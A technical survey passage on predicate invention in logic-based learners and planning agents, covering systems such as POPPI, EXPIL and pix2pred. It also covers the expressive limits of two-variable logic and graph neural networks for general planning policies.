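In another test, Metagol had to find a rule that separates ten eastbound from ten westbound trains, a puzzle from a 1994 machine learning competition. In about 45 seconds, it found a rule that uses two invented predicates. The rule was equivalent to the winning entry, which had taken about a day to find on a much slower computer. One predicate is true if the first carriage is closed or a later carriage carries a triangle. The other is true if the first carriage is short or the rest of the train would count as eastbound. Neither matches an ordinary concept as neatly as "parent" does.

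Metagol's weakness is that people must supply the metarules, and it can't find a solution that needs one they left out. POPPI, Cropper and Morel's system, needs only a list of the available predicates and limits on the number of variables, literals and clauses. It adds predicate invention to an earlier learner, POPPER, which makes the two easy to compare.

POPPI repeatedly generates a program that satisfies its current constraints, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to add constraints. If a program implies a negative example, POPPI discards all more general programs, because they would imply it too. If a program misses a positive example, POPPI discards all more specific ones. If a program implies none of the positive examples, POPPI also discards larger programs that contain a version of it as a separate part, because that part contributes nothing.

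This search can also use new predicates. If a program can have at most n clauses, POPPI can invent up to n − 1 predicates, and it infers their argument types from how the program uses them. It tries smaller programs first, so it invents a predicate only when doing so gives a solution at least as short as any other.

### What POPPI gained and what it cost

Cropper and Morel designed two experiments to favor invention. In one, a robot on a 100 by 100 grid had to learn to move right exactly k times, for k = 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The only background predicate was "right", which moves the robot one step. Each task had ten positive examples and k − 1 negative examples in which the robot moved too few steps. The learners had two minutes, and the researchers repeated each task five times.

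For 16 steps, POPPI can use this program with 10 literals:

```
f(A,B) ← inv(A,C), inv(C,D), inv(D,E), inv(E,B)
inv(A,B) ← right(A,C), right(C,D), right(D,E), right(E,B)
```

POPPER needs one clause with 17 literals. Metagol can double the distance with each new predicate, so four clauses are enough. Metagol was the fastest system when its metarules excluded recursion, but it performed poorly when they allowed recursion. POPPI performed well in both settings and did far better than POPPER.

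In the comparison with POPPER, the settings allowed at most five conditions per clause, so from k = 8 onward, no program without an invented predicate could solve the task. POPPER quickly reported this, but Cropper and Morel recorded its learning time as the full two minutes allowed, so the size of the gap in learning time depends partly on the time limit.

In the other experiment, the learners had to find the kth letter in a shuffled alphabet, for values of k from 2 to 14. The background contained "head", which gives the first item of a list, and "tail", which gives the rest. Each task had one positive example, and the other 25 letters served as negative examples. A direct solution applies "tail" k − 1 times and then "head", so invention again shortens the program by grouping repeated steps. The results were much like those for the robot.

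The last experiment measured how much worse a learner does if it looks for new predicates when they aren't useful. It used ten programming puzzles, such as finding a duplicate in a list or checking whether a list is in order. For each puzzle, Cropper and Morel gave the learners ten positive and ten negative examples and tested the resulting programs on 2,000 more. POPPI's accuracy was the same as POPPER's on nine puzzles and one percentage point lower on finding duplicates (98% against 99%), because POPPI sometimes ran out of time. Metagol did no better than chance on seven puzzles.

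POPPI took longer overall because it had more programs to consider. Its ten average times add up to 168 seconds, almost 50% more than POPPER's 114. Finding duplicates took POPPI 91 seconds on average and POPPER 48, while computing the length of a list took POPPI 25 seconds and POPPER 16. Cropper and Morel write that POPPER was faster in every case and that the difference was always less than double, but their table has an exception to each claim. POPPI was slightly faster at checking whether a list is in order (32 seconds against 35), and it took more than three times as long as POPPER to check whether an item belongs to a list (0.7 seconds against 0.2).

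That overhead seems modest, but it may depend on the limits placed on the search. The appendix gives a maximum of two clauses for these puzzles, although the main text gives three. With two clauses, POPPI could invent only one predicate at a time, and a less restricted search might add more overhead. POPPI also repeats some work. After rejecting a program for moving the robot too few steps, POPPI may test another that makes the same moves in a different order.

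### Names and thresholds

An invented predicate begins as a symbol such as inv1. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that predicates without meaningful names are hard to understand and reuse, and proposes using language models to name them. Language models can also suggest the predicates themselves. *ADVENT* (2026) describes a system that, when the background predicates are insufficient, gives them to a language model along with some of the examples. The model proposes a new predicate with a name and a definition, such as one that is true if a train has a red car. The logic programming language Prolog then checks that the definition runs and evaluates it on the examples.

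*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes solving predicate invention with language models as a research program, not a completed result. Checks like these can show that a predicate is consistent with stated premises, but not that it corresponds to a regularity in nature.

Some rules also need a number that the learner has to work out. In the tasks of *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025), a person in a network becomes active if someone two links away has an influence score above some threshold. A learner that couldn't invent predicates failed on all but the simplest task. When it could invent a predicate for "two links away", it found the right pattern of links, but its accuracy stayed poor because it couldn't adjust the threshold. The scores were already among the background facts, but the learner needed a separate program to fit the threshold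 to them.

### Facts that no definition can supply

Defining a new predicate doesn't help if the necessary facts are missing. Suppose the background contains only "parent" facts and the target is "grandmother". Two families have identical recorded facts, in which Kim is a parent of Lee and Lee is a parent of Max, but Kim is a woman in one family and a man in the other. Kim is Max's grandmother only in the first family, yet every set of rules gives the same answer for both. Adding "grandparent", "ancestor" or any other predicate defined from "parent" doesn't change this.

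In the notation of the equal-values test, let g(s) be the base facts in situation s. An invented predicate p is computed from these facts, so p(s) = h(g(s)) for some fixed rule h. Therefore

$$g(s) = g(s') \;\Rightarrow\; p(s) = p(s').$$

If a learner cannot distinguish two situations using the predicates it was given, it still cannot after defining new ones from them. In the maze example, no predicate defined from the distances to the goal could replace "path clear".

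Kleene's theorem doesn't remove this limit. The new axioms are shorter than the infinite theory they replace, but they imply exactly the same sentences in the original language.

A learner can sometimes recover missing facts from its examples instead. From an example in which Kim is Max's grandmother, it can infer that Kim is a woman and add this as a fact. But the example doesn't reveal anyone else's sex. Muggleton and colleagues give a similar case in which Metagol learns "ancestor" from incomplete family records. To explain why Jake is an ancestor of Bob, it adds the fact that Ted is Bob's father. The example alone doesn't establish this, because it would fit equally well if Ted were Bob's mother.

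Metagol also filled gaps in real data from NELL, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that collects facts by reading web pages. It learned that an athlete's home stadium is the home stadium of the athlete's team, then reasoned backward to infer facts missing from the database. Muggleton and colleagues list six of these guesses, and internet searches confirmed four. The other two wrongly assigned basketball players to the Los Angeles Lakers. NELL had recorded the Lakers as the only home team at the Staples Center, but four teams played there.

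## Games, MiniHack and robot planning: agents that invent predicates

In the family examples, the facts were already in words and someone had labeled examples of the target. An agent in a game or on a robot usually starts from coordinates, and nobody tells it which predicate to look for, so its designers need another signal that a new predicate is useful. EXPIL uses the recorded moves of an agent that already plays the game. A learner tested in the game world MiniHack uses its own failed predictions, and a robot planner uses an estimate of how long planning will take.

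### EXPIL: a distance at which to jump

In *EXPIL*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove most of the manual work from NUDGE, a rule-based agent whose predicates people wrote for each game. People give EXPIL the objects' positions, two measurements (the distance and the direction from one object to another) and one ready-made predicate, which is true when an object such as a key is absent. A teacher, usually a trained neural agent, plays the game, and EXPIL receives 800 recorded states for each action.

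EXPIL first divides the measurements into narrow ranges. In Getout, where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door without touching an enemy, it uses 100 ranges of distance and 90 four-degree sectors of direction. Each range gives a candidate predicate for each pair of objects, such as "the enemy is between 4% and 5% of the maximum distance away".

EXPIL then scores the candidates for one action at a time. Let S⁺ be the recorded states in which the teacher took the action, S⁻ the states in which it did something else, and r(s) the candidate's degree of truth in state s. The two scores are

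$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{s \in S^+} r(s), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{s \in S^-} \big(1 - r(s)\big).$$

Candidates with narrow ranges are rarely true, so they have high sufficiency and low necessity. For the action "jump", only 1.7% of the candidates had a necessity above 0.1. EXPIL keeps the best candidates and builds rules from them, adding one condition at a time.

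The more interesting invented predicates come from joining rules that differ only in their ranges. Suppose four neighboring ranges are each true in 20% of the jump states and 2% of the others. Each has a necessity of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.98, while a predicate that is true when any of the four is true has a necessity of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.92. Joining all 100 ranges would give a predicate that is always true, with a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. EXPIL therefore starts with a wide combination and repeatedly drops the least helpful range until the sufficiency passes a threshold. The agent then plays the game and adjusts the weights of its rules to earn more reward, as NUDGE does.

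One predicate that EXPIL invented in Getout is true when the enemy is between 4% and 8% of the maximum distance away. Sha and colleagues interpret it as a safe distance for jumping. One rule that uses it is to jump if the key is gone and the enemy is both at this distance and within a particular four-degree sector.

| Game | Random | PPO | NUDGE, no task-specific predicates | EXPIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
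| Getout | −22.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Sha and colleagues withheld NUDGE's usual predicates to make the comparison fair, and NUDGE then did worse than random play in two of the three games. The table therefore shows that inventing predicates helps when nobody has written them, but it has no column for an agent with full background knowledge. In the original NUDGE study, the agent scored 5.7 in Loot with its hand-written predicates, well above EXPIL's 4.3, although the two studies may have set up the game differently. PPO also scored slightly higher than EXPIL in Loot, which doesn't fit Sha and colleagues' general claim that EXPIL outperforms purely neural agents.

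The two measurements limit what EXPIL can invent. Like GRAIL's "close by", its predicates can't distinguish an approaching enemy from a retreating one.

### A failed prediction in a field of lava

EXPIL needs a teacher, but the agent in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) learns from its own mistakes while it plays. It learns rules about how the world changes, and an off-the-shelf planner uses those rules to choose actions. The predicates it invents are therefore part of a model of the environment, whereas EXPIL's are part of a policy.

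The agent describes each state as a set of facts. At every step, its model predicts which facts will appear or disappear and leaves all other facts unchanged. If a predicted change doesn't happen, the learner deletes the rules that predicted it. If a change happens that no rule predicted, the learner looks for a new rule and may invent a predicate in the process.

Suppose the agent steps into lava for the first time. Its model predicted a change of position, but the new state also contains the fact that the agent is dead. The learner makes this fact the conclusion of a rule. To find the conditions, it fills in rule templates and invents predicates where the known ones don't fit, much as Metagol does. One template is

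$$P(x,y) \leftarrow Q(x,y),\; R(y).$$

Filling Q with "moving to a cell" and R with "lava" gives "moving into lava", which the rule for dying can use. The learner also keeps a register of its definitions, so it reuses an existing predicate instead of inventing a duplicate. In the model it learned, an invented predicate for "moving" appears in both the rule for changing position and the rule for dying.

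Crespo-Fernández and colleagues tested the agent on Lava Crossing, a task from MiniHack, a collection of small environments based on the dungeon game NetHack. On a 10 by 10 grid, the agent failed in its first episode and reached the goal in its second. A PPO agent with a pretrained image network first succeeded in episode 129 and began to converge around episode 300. The symbolic model had settled at 43 rules after 23 steps, and 28 of those rules define invented predicates. It worked on a larger grid without further learning.

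The gap between 2 episodes and 129 reflects much more than predicate invention. People gave the symbolic agent its basic predicates, their types, the rule templates and a routine that works out which cells are adjacent, and the agent also used a planner. PPO had to learn all of this through its network. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues say that a logic-based learner should be expected to win on a grid. PPO is also the only baseline, so the experiment can't show how the invented predicates compare with a vocabulary in which a person has written "moving into lava". A person could write that predicate easily, since the learner builds its new predicates from the supplied ones.

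It is also unclear how many of the 43 rules are right. The model keeps every rule that the agent's experience hasn't contradicted, and that experience is only 23 steps long. For example, if the agent's one death happened beside a wall, a rule that predicts death beside walls could remain until the agent walks safely along one.

### Choosing predicates that make planning fast

A model can also predict well and still be a poor basis for planning. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) therefore chooses predicates by how quickly a robot can plan with them.

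In bilevel planning, the planner first finds a sequence of symbolic steps, such as picking up one block and stacking it on another. It then looks for the numbers each step needs, such as the coordinates of a grip, and checks them in a simulator. If no numbers work, it tries another sequence.

People supply the object types and their numeric features, the robot's basic skills, an exact model of what each action does, and the predicates needed to state goals. For stacking blocks, the goal predicates are "on" and "on the table". The system also learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations produced by a planner with hand-written predicates, so the invented predicates depend partly on the hand-written ones.

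A grammar generates the candidate predicates. The simplest compare one feature of one object with a constant, such as "the gripper is at most half open". The grammar can also negate a predicate or state that it holds for all objects of a type. The system considers the 200 simplest candidates, leaving out any that match an earlier one in every recorded state.

Testing a set of predicates properly would mean training several neural networks and running the full planner, which is far too slow to repeat for every set. Silver and colleagues estimate the planning time instead. For each candidate set, the system learns what every action requires and changes, then lists symbolic plans for the training tasks. If a plan has n steps and the demonstration has n*, the estimated probability that the robot can carry out the plan is

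$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^{|n - n^*|}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-5}.$$

A plan as long as the demonstration gets a probability of nearly 1, and a plan one step shorter or longer gets about 1 in 100,000. Shorter plans get a low probability because the demonstrations are close to optimal, so a shortcut that worked would probably have appeared in them. The estimated time grows with the number of states the search examines and the number of plans it has to try. Starting from the goal predicates, the system adds whichever candidate lowers this estimate most, and stops when none lowers it.

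In the blocks task, with only the predicates "on" and "on the table", the planner produces plans that stack blocks the robot has never picked up. Adding "holding" rules out these plans. Adding "nothing above" then rules out plans that pick up a covered block, and adding "hand empty" rules out plans in which the robot holds two blocks at once.

The table gives the share of new tasks solved within ten seconds, averaged over ten runs of 50 tasks, and the time spent learning.

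| Environment | Invented | Hand-written | Goal predicates only | Learning time, invented | Learning time, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace1D | 98.6% | 98.4% | 39.6% | 625 s | 177 s |
| Blocks | 98.4% | 98.6% | 3.2% | 10,237 s | 102 s |
| Painting | 100% | 99.6% | 0% | 18,395 s | 565 s |
| Tools | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 18,666 s | 167 s |

The other two systems lack this direct comparison, in which the invented predicates performed about as well as the hand-written ones. They took far longer to learn, up to about 100 times as long, but that is computer time rather than an engineer's. In PickPlace1D, where a robot moves blocks onto targets along a line, planning was faster with the invented predicates, averaging 0.006 seconds against 0.045 with the hand-written ones. The system invented equivalents of the two hand-written predicates and two more, "this block is on no target"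 and "no block covers this target". The first of these additions stops the planner from considering moves of blocks that are already in place.

In Tools, a screwdriver fits a screw only if their shapes are similar, but the grammar cannot produce a predicate that compares a feature of one object with a feature of another. The planner makes up for this by trying a different plan when the simulator rejects the first. When Silver and colleagues allowed only one plan per task, the success rate fell from 96.8% to 42.8%. With retries, the missing relation added search time more than it reduced success, because the robot could check its plans before acting. A SCoBot or a NUDGE agent chooses actions directly from its vocabulary, without such a check.

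Silver and colleagues also tried choosing predicates by how accurately they predict the next symbolic state. For Blocks, the goal predicates and "holding" were enough to predict the demonstrations, so this method added no others, and the planner solved only 19% of the new tasks. A learner that invents predicates only after a failed prediction, like the one in the lava task, might have stopped at the same point.

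### Vision-language models that propose predicates

The grammar works only when someone has already reduced the scene to useful numbers. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) added a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The paper's system, pix2pred, gives the model pictures from a demonstration and the names of the actions, and the model proposes predicates such as NoObjectsOnTop(table). The same model later labels each predicate true or false in new pictures. The system then selects a small subset of the predicates using a version of Silver and colleagues' planning estimate.

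That last step was essential because the model usually proposed more than 100 predicates, and a planner that used them all failed completely. Letting the model select the predicates worked better but left redundant ones, such as "raw" as well as "cooked" for a burger patty. *ExoPredicator* (2025) also uses a vision-language model to propose predicates and a planning score to select them. Its prompt tells the model to avoid predicates that merely combine others with "and", "or" or "not", a kind that Silver and colleagues' grammar produces in large numbers.

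Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, using six human demonstrations of cleaning a table and ten of using a juicer. It produced a correct plan in all 15 cleaning trials and in 10 of 15 juicer trials. A vision-language model that saw the same demonstrations and planned directly succeeded in 11 cleaning trials and 5 juicer trials. All of pix2pred's failures on these real tasks came from misjudging whether a predicate was true. People still had to name the robot's skills, describe every relevant object unambiguously and supply a few predicates. The predicates supplied for the cleaning task included "holding" and "hand empty", two of those that Silver and colleagues' system had to invent in Blocks.

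The right predicates are of limited use if the robot can't tell when they are true. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, ran pix2pred on two other tabletop tasks, where it failed to propose "hand empty". When they gave it a correct set of predicates, it still found workable plans for only 33% of the new scenes in one task and 18% in the other. When they also corrected some of the model's true-or-false judgments, these figures rose to 73% and 87%.

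Their own system, UniPred, reached 92% and 98%. It uses a language model only to guess which actions make a predicate true or false. A neural classifier then searches the demonstrations for something visible that changes in that pattern, and if it finds nothing, the language model guesses again. Wang and colleagues still supply the object types, the skills, the goal predicates and any properties that never change, such as color. The comparison with pix2pred isn't quite even, since UniPred trains its classifiers on demonstrations of the tasks while pix2pred uses a general-purpose model's judgment.

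### Can people read the inventions?

A predicate from a vision-language model has a readable name, but the rule for when it is true is hidden in a network, as in GRAIL. UniPred's predicates have labels such as P_toy_table_0, so a reader also has to work out what they mean. The predicates invented by EXPIL and by Silver and colleagues' system have explicit definitions, but people can easily read too much into them.

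In one of Silver and colleagues' runs on Blocks, the predicate that serves as "holding" is true when a block's height is above 0.875. The system selected height even though the robot's data also directly record whether it is gripping the block. The height test matches the grip record as long as only held blocks get that high, but a block in a very tall tower might too. Replacing the formula with the word "holding" would hide this condition.

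A stranger formula, from the Tools environment, uses only familiar symbols, but its meaning takes a little work to figure out. It states that every nail is on every contraption. Each task has at least two contraptions and a nail can be on only one at a time, so the formula is true only when there are no nails. The system lists the formula's negation as a requirement for picking up a nail, and this negation means only that the task contains a nail.

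EXPIL's agents are hard to understand mainly because they have so many rules. "The enemy is between 4% and 8% away" is clear enough, but the agent for Loot has 101 weighted rules, and when several apply at once, the choice between them depends on learned weights that come with no explanation.

Language models can help name predicates. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* hid the names of 26 predicates in short hand-made programs about family, arithmetic and co-authorship, and had seven models suggest new ones. GPT-4o and o3-mini each got 25 right, Gemini 1.5 Flash 21 and the weakest model 1. These models are old, so their mistakes are more informative than their scores. Three models named a predicate "divisible by" when it meant "is a divisor of", which reverses the relation. Fourteen people also rated the suggestions. They gave the correct family names the highest marks overall,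 but four of them gave full marks to "ancestor" as a name for "parent", and another four gave it half marks. "Ancestor" might pass as a label, but a rule that used it in place of "parent" would apply to many more people.

The test is also easier than the real problem, because nearly all of the predicates had an ordinary name before the researchers hid it. Only one came from a learner, POPPER, which had invented it for a road network, where it meant that a road or a one-way street links two places. Four of the six models tested on it found a suitable name. For 24 chemical predicates from a real dataset, the suggestions were so hard to judge without an expert that the researchers counted this case as a failure. There may be no good word for some of the inventions above, such as the one about nails and contraptions.

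### Would another agent use the same predicates?

Even when people can read an invented predicate, it may be specific to the system that invented it. Silver and colleagues reran their method on Blocks with a different heuristic, the formula a planner uses to estimate how far it is from the goal. This time the system invented "not on any block" and did not use the textbook predicate "clear", which means nothing is on the block and the robot isn't holding it. The search created 122 nodes on average with these predicates, compared with 3,883 with the hand-written ones. Under the original heuristic, the node counts for the two vocabularies had been almost equal, at 2,949 and 2,941. On a separate problem with 36 blocks, the planner found a plan in 12.5 seconds with the invented predicates but found none in two hours with the standard ones.

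The robot, blocks and goals were the same both times. "Not on any block" helped because it compensated for a weakness in one heuristic, so an agent that doesn't plan with that heuristic has no particular reason to use it.

The lava model is different, because "moving into lava kills the agent" is true whichever agent is playing. But the PPO agent could learn to cross the grid without representing that rule, perhaps by reacting to the color of the next cell, so a correct model of the environment doesn't show what an agent relies on.

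EXPIL comes closest to describing another agent, since it scores its candidate predicates on a teacher's recorded moves. But those scores are only frequencies, so in Pong, "the ball is above the paddle" and "the opponent is above the paddle" would have nearly the same necessity and sufficiency, whichever of them the teacher was following. EXPIL also adjusts its rules to increase reward after inventing predicates, so a high score doesn't mean the finished agent plays like its teacher.

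Moving only the enemy, while keeping it in the same direction from the player, would test whether the teacher in Getout uses the jumping distance, much as moving one paddle would in Pong. If the teacher relies on the invented predicate, it should jump equally often when the enemy is at 5% and 7% of the maximum distance, and at a different rate when the enemy is at 9%. If the teacher's behavior changes gradually over the whole range, the predicate roughly summarizes something the teacher computes in another way.

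## Planning problems: what a fixed relational language cannot express

The rules for combining predicates limit what an agent can express, whether people write the predicates or the agent invents them. The block-stacking agent, for example, had no negation. Researchers in automated planning, where programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal, have compared the known limits of several logics with what neural networks learn.

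A planning *domain* consists of predicates and actions, such as "on" and "pick up" for stacking blocks. An *instance* adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. The predicates are the same in every instance but the number of objects varies, so a rule that works for five blocks may fail for fifty.

### Two variables and counting

First-order logic builds sentences from predicates with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". C2 is the part of it that has only two variables, x and y, but can also count. Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, gives an example about graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links:

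$$\exists^{\geq 17}x\;\exists^{\geq 5}y\;\; E(x,y).$$

E(x, y) means that x and y are linked, so the sentence means that at least 17 nodes have at least five neighbors each.

A formula can also reuse a variable. This one is true of a node x if a path of two links leads from it to a red node:

$$\exists y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \exists x\,(E(y,x) \wedge red(x))\big).$$

The inner x no longer refers to the starting node. By reusing variables like this, C2 can describe a path of any fixed length. But it can't express that three nodes are all linked to one another, because that takes three variables at once.

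### A ring and two triangles

A ring of six nodes and a graph made of two separate triangles satisfy exactly the same C2 sentences. However, only the ring is connected, meaning that its links lead from any node to any other.

A procedure called color refinement, or the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, shows why. It starts with every node the same color. After each round, two nodes have the same color only if they had the same color before and their neighbors' colors matched, counting repeats. The procedure stops when a round splits no group of same-colored nodes. The table applies it to the ring and the triangles, and to another pair of graphs for comparison.

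| Round | Line of six | Line of three plus a triangle | Ring of six | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 white | 6 white | 6 white | 6 white |
| 1 | 2 red (one neighbor), 4 blue (two neighbors) | 2 red, 4 blue | 6 blue | 6 blue |
| 2 | the blue nodes split: 2 have a red and a blue neighbor, 2 have two blue neighbors | the blue nodes split: 1 has two red neighbors, 3 have two blue neighbors | no change | no change |

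The second round separates the first pair of graphs. In the ring and the triangles, every node has two blue neighbors, so further rounds change nothing. Color refinement gives two graphs the same number of nodes of each color exactly when they satisfy the same C2 sentences. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) uses this result, which dates from 1992, to analyze neural networks. The ring and the triangles therefore satisfy the same C2 sentences, but only the ring is connected, so no C2 sentence can express that a graph is connected.

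Graph neural networks have the same limit because they work in much the same way. The network stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each node. In each layer, it combines each node's vector with those of its neighbors to get a new one. It uses the same formula at every node, so nodes with the same color after three rounds have the same vector after three layers, provided all the vectors were equal at the start. The network then adds up the vectors to compute its output. This output is the same for the ring and the two triangles whatever the network's weights are, so training can't make it distinguish them.

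A stronger procedure colors pairs of nodes. To update the color of a pair (u, v), it considers the colors of (u, w) and (w, v) together for every node w. Linked nodes share a neighbor in a triangle but not in the ring, so the procedure tells the graphs apart in the first round. It distinguishes the same graphs as C3, which has three variables.

### Paths of any length

With three variables, a formula can describe long paths between two particular nodes. Let P₁(x, y) mean that x and y share a link, and define

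$$P_{2k}(x,y) = \exists z\,\big(P_k(x,z) \wedge P_k(z,y)\big).$$

Ten doublings give a formula for paths of 1,024 links, but no single first-order formula covers paths of every length, however many variables it has. For each formula there is some distance d such that its truth depends only on how many nodes have each kind of surroundings within d steps. A graph made of one ring of 10d nodes and a graph made of two separate rings of 5d nodes have the same number of nodes, and within d steps of any node, both look like a plain line. The formula is therefore true of both graphs or of neither, although only the single ring has a path between every two nodes.

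Planners get around this with rules that refer to themselves. In PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, such rules are called axioms. Grundke and Röger (2026), in *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)*, use this one as an example:

$$path(x,y) \leftarrow E(x,y) \vee \exists z\,\big(E(x,z) \wedge path(z,y)\big).$$

The planner starts with no "path" facts and applies the rule repeatedly. Suppose arrows lead from a to b, from b to c and from c to d. The first round adds path(a,b), path(b,c) and path(c,d), the second adds path(a,c) and path(b,d), and the third adds path(a,d). The fourth adds nothing. The facts now form the *least fixed point* of the rule, the smallest set that another application leaves unchanged. A larger graph takes more rounds, but the rule stays the same. (The invented predicate "ancestor" in the family examples works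 the same way.)

Adding such definitions to first-order logic gives least fixed point logic. Grundke and Röger proved that PDDL axioms can express exactly what this logic can. The PDDL standard allows "not" only in front of predicates that actions change directly. Many researchers also allow it in front of a derived predicate such as "path" once all the facts about that predicate are complete, which makes it easy to write that no node has a path back to itself. Grundke and Röger showed that this adds no expressive power by giving a method for removing the extra negations. The method uses axioms that compare the rounds in which facts first appear. These axioms identify the facts that never appear, so a new predicate can stand for "no path".

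The result also shows that earlier planning research was wrong to assume that a simpler rule language, stratified Datalog, is just as expressive. One counterexample is a two-player game in which a position is winning if the player has a move after which every reply leads to a winning position. The popular planner Fast Downward translates this definition into two predicates that each depend on the other's negation, which its rules do not allow.

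### Policies for every instance

A general policy has to solve every instance of a domain, including instances far larger than those in training. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, describe one for removing everything on top of a particular block. If the gripper is empty, the policy picks up the highest block above the target, and if the gripper is full, the policy puts the held block down elsewhere. With n blocks above the target, the task takes 2n − 1 actions (n pickups and n − 1 put-downs), plus one more put-down if the gripper is already holding a block. Formulas in C2 can express the value of n up to any fixed limit by following the chain of blocks upward.

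They trained a relational graph neural network to predict the number of actions left in small instances. In this network, messages pass through facts. For example, on(A, B) takes the vectors for blocks A and B and sends a message back to each. The policy then chooses the action that leads to the state with the lowest prediction. Across 11 kinds of task, the best version solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them in the fewest possible actions. The six longer solutions were all in Rovers, a planetary exploration domain whose optimal policy needs three variables.

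The researchers also tried to recover their hand-written features from the trained networks with a linear formula. For the task of clearing a block, the total error for the two features was only 0.16. For the task of putting one block on another, the error for six features was 0.96. Two of those features were the numbers of blocks above each of the two blocks, and replacing them with their sum reduced the error to 0.23. The number of actions left depends only on that sum, and the network had apparently learned the sum without the separate counts. The network's feature could be defined from the relations people had listed, but they had divided it into two counts.

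A trained network of this kind has a fixed reach, like a first-order formula, because its number of layers limits how far information can travel. Ståhlberg and colleagues put the longest path it can measure at twice the number of layers, while *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) puts it at the number of layers. All these networks had 30 layers, so the limit is either 60 or 30 steps.

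### The two triangles in Logistics

The ring and the triangles appear almost unchanged in Logistics, a standard domain about delivering packages. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an instance with two cities, each with one truck, one airplane and one location. Package 1 must reach city 1, and package 2 must reach city 2. In one state, each package is in the truck of its destination city, and two unloading actions reach the goal. In the other state, the packages are in each other's trucks, so both must change to a plane and fly to the other city, which takes eight actions.

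We can draw each state as a graph by linking each package to its truck, each truck to its city, and each city to the package that belongs there. In the first state, package 1, truck 1 and city 1 form a triangle, as do package 2, truck 2 and city 2. In the second state, the same six objects form a single ring. A C2 formula can't express that a package is in a truck that is in the package's destination city, because this involves a package, a truck and a city at once.

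Other domains need a third variable for similar reasons. In Grid, a key opens a lock if they have the same shape, so the condition relates the key, the lock and the shape. In Vacuum, a simplified version of Rovers, each cleaning robot has its own map, so every possible move involves a robot and two places. When the robots shared one map, Ståhlberg and colleagues' 2021 network found the shortest plan in all 20 test problems. With separate maps, it did so in four of 20 problems with at most five robots, and in one of 20 with no limit on the number of robots.

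Drexler and colleagues searched 18 domains and variants for pairs of states that color refinement can't separate. If the two states in such a pair have different numbers of actions left, the pair fails the equal-values test for predicting that number. They found no inseparable pairs in 11 of the 18. The table shows how many pairs failed the test in six of the other seven. The second column gives the counts after they marked each goal condition as met or not and searched again.

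| Domain | Color refinement | With goal conditions marked | Coloring pairs (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 537 | 273 | 0 |
| Blocks (four actions) | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Ferry | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Logistics | 131 | 94 | 0 |
| Satellite | 4,226 | 762 | 0 |

Marking the goals doesn't help with the Logistics pair above, because both packages are still in trucks and neither goal is met in either state.

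Studies disagree about Rovers. Drexler and colleagues found no inseparable pairs among its 39 million states, although its optimal policy is supposed to need three variables. They suspect their instances weren't varied enough. They checked every pair of states in small instances, whereas Horčík and Šír sampled pairs from larger ones and found the opposite pattern, with conflicts in Rovers but none in Barman, Blocks, Logistics or Satellite. A search that finds no conflict is therefore weak evidence that two variables are enough.

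### Networks that store pairs of objects

A network could get the full power of C3 by storing a vector for every triple of objects, but 50 objects form 125,000 triples. In their 2024 paper, Ståhlberg and colleagues instead store vectors for pairs, of which there are 2,500. They also add facts connecting the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C), but only when A and B appear together in a fact about the state or goal, and so do B and C. They change only the network's input.

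The table shows how many of 20 test problems each network solved in domains that need three variables. The Edge Transformer, an existing design with the expressive power of C3, can't handle predicates that take three objects.

| Domain | Objects only | Pairs, selected connections | Pairs, all connections | Edge Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Logistics | 10 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
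| Rovers | 9 | 14 | 11 | – |
| Vacuum | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Visitall, with coordinates | 5 | 20 | 19 | 3 |

The original network's perfect score in Vacuum is misleading, because that network took 4,317 actions in total, while the network with selected connections took 192. The test program prevented policies from returning to states they had already visited, so even a policy that chose actions poorly could eventually reach the goal. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* reports a similar result in Logistics. Its policy solved only 3 of 22 problems when it chose successor states at random according to its learned probabilities. It solved 17 when it always chose the most probable state it hadn't visited, but in the 15 problems with a known shortest plan, its plans were 77 times as long as the shortest ones.

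More expressive power didn't always produce better policies. Using all the connections is in theory at least as expressive as selecting them, but it gave worse results in four of the five domains. In Gripper, where two variables are enough, adding the selected connections reduced the number of problems solved from all 18 to 11. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that the extra messages slowed training. They also doubt that most planning domains need everything C3 can express.

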